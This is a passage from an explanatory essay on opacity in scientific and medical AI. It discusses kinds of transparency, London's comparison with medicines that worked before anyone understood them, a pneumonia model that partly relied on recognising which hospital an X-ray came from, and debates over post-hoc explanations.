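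People wrote these simulations from known physics, without machine learning, yet the simulations became opaque because so many assumptions interact. Doboszewski and Elder consider them the most troubling source of opacity in the cases they studied, which suggests that replacing neural networks with hand-written programs would not always make science more transparent.

### What needs explaining, and to whom

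Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, thinks philosophers have been too quick to accept a good track record as enough. One of her examples is the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes particles together about 600 million times a second. Its computers keep the data from about 100 of those collisions and discard the rest. Physicists have considered using neural networks for this sorting, but some called the idea "a nightmare" because they wouldn't know why the network threw a collision away.

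Their worry is more serious here than with asteroid trails, because nobody can look back at the discarded data. Physicists could save a random sample of the discarded collisions, but it would probably contain none of the extremely rare ones they most want to find.

Creel separates three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing the general rule that a program follows, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that rule, and run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular run, with its data and hardware. A scientist can have one without the others. If she learns that a skin classifier responds to rulers in images, she knows something about its rule even if she can't say which weights detect them. If one classification is wrong because a camera damaged the file, she needs run transparency to find the fault, since knowing the rule would not reveal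 it. Scientists who can't have all three kinds can therefore ask for the one that suits their problem.

Zednik adds that people with different jobs need different explanations of the same system, such as a program that helps a bank decide who gets a loan. A clerk has to know what information to enter and what the output means. An engineer improving the program has to know about the variables between input and output. An examiner from a regulator wants to know whether it complies with privacy and anti-discrimination law, and a rejected applicant may want to know why it rated her a bad risk. The bank might trust the program because its customers usually repay, but that record doesn't explain the applicant's rating or show whether the program treats her fairly.

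### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors have long relied on treatments they could not explain. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and nobody knew how it relieved pain until the 1970s. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, and researchers are still unsure why it works. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London used this history to argue against demanding explanations from medical AI. He thinks careful evidence of accuracy should matter more than an explanation, partly because medical theories are so often incomplete or wrong.

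The treatment of irregular heartbeats shows that a convincing theory can be dangerous. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress the extra beats. The drugs suppressed the beats as expected, but in a trial reported in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

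A drug trial may still predict future results better than a trial of an AI model. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, and human bodies differ within limits. A model's inputs may come from new cameras, new patients and new record-keeping practices, and developers may update the model itself. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. It scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two systems but 0.815 on X-rays from a third, on a scale where guessing would score 0.5.

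The researchers found a likely reason. About 34 per cent of the X-rays from one hospital system showed pneumonia, compared with only about 1 per cent from the other. A network could recognise which system an X-ray came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so it could do well partly by identifying the source. More tests at the same two systems would have given the same high score. Someone who knew what information the network was using could have predicted the trouble before a third hospital bought it.

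London's defenders can reply that drugs also fail in new circumstances, such as when patients take them with other medicines, and that doctors respond by monitoring patients and running more trials. Hospitals can do the same with models. Monitoring is sensible, but it finds a failure only after the failure has begun to affect patients, and only if somebody eventually learns the right diagnosis.

### Explanations that are not quite true

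Hatherley and colleagues defend using approximate explanations from a second program. These "post-hoc" explanations, such as a coloured overlay on the important parts of an X-ray, may not match what the model does, as Rudin objected. In one experiment, explanations with no information in them produced as much trust as genuine ones. In another, people and AI together did worse with explanations than without.

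Hatherley and colleagues reply that human experts are no different, since a doctor's stated reasons often don't match how she reached her judgement, and her colleagues still find them useful. They cite a 2024 study in which radiologists using an AI system to look for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also saw overlays. With the overlays, the radiologists were more likely to accept the system's correct verdicts and overrule its mistakes. In another study, explanations helped people predict how changing a model's input would change its output.

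This defence applies reliabilism to the explanations themselves, since it justifies them by the better decisions they lead to, not by how accurately they describe the network. Because the results are so mixed, a hospital would have to test a particular kind of overlay on its own doctors. Hatherley and colleagues also suggest making doctors record their own opinion before they see the system's output, so that they are less likely to accept it without thinking. They don't claim that post-hoc explanations solve the black box problem, which they regard as several problems that need different remedies.

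### What a good record leaves out

An example from cosmology shows how hard it can be to know where a model's track record stops applying. In 2022, Francisco Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues trained a network on simulated galaxies to estimate the density of matter in a whole simulated universe from the properties of one galaxy. Its estimates were accurate to within about 10 per cent, but it failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations. A network trained on the second set failed on the first. Both sets are serious attempts to model the real universe. Doboszewski and Elder point out that, because the network is opaque, nobody can easily tell what it learned or whether differences between the simulations caused the failure. An astronomer therefore has no good reason to trust either network's estimate from a real galaxy.

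An explanation can also lead to things that nobody has tried. Doctors had prescribed aspirin successfully for seventy years without knowing that its pain relief and the stomach bleeding it can cause had the same origin. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and inflammation but also protect the lining of the stomach.

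In the 1990s, biochemists found that the body has two versions of the enzyme that aspirin blocks, one more involved in inflammation and the other in protecting the stomach. Chemists then designed drugs to block mainly the first. The new drugs were easier on the stomach, as the theory predicted. But in 2004 the manufacturer of Vioxx, one of these drugs, withdrew it after a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Chemists could use the theory to decide what kind of drug to make, but they still needed a trial to find out whether it was safe.
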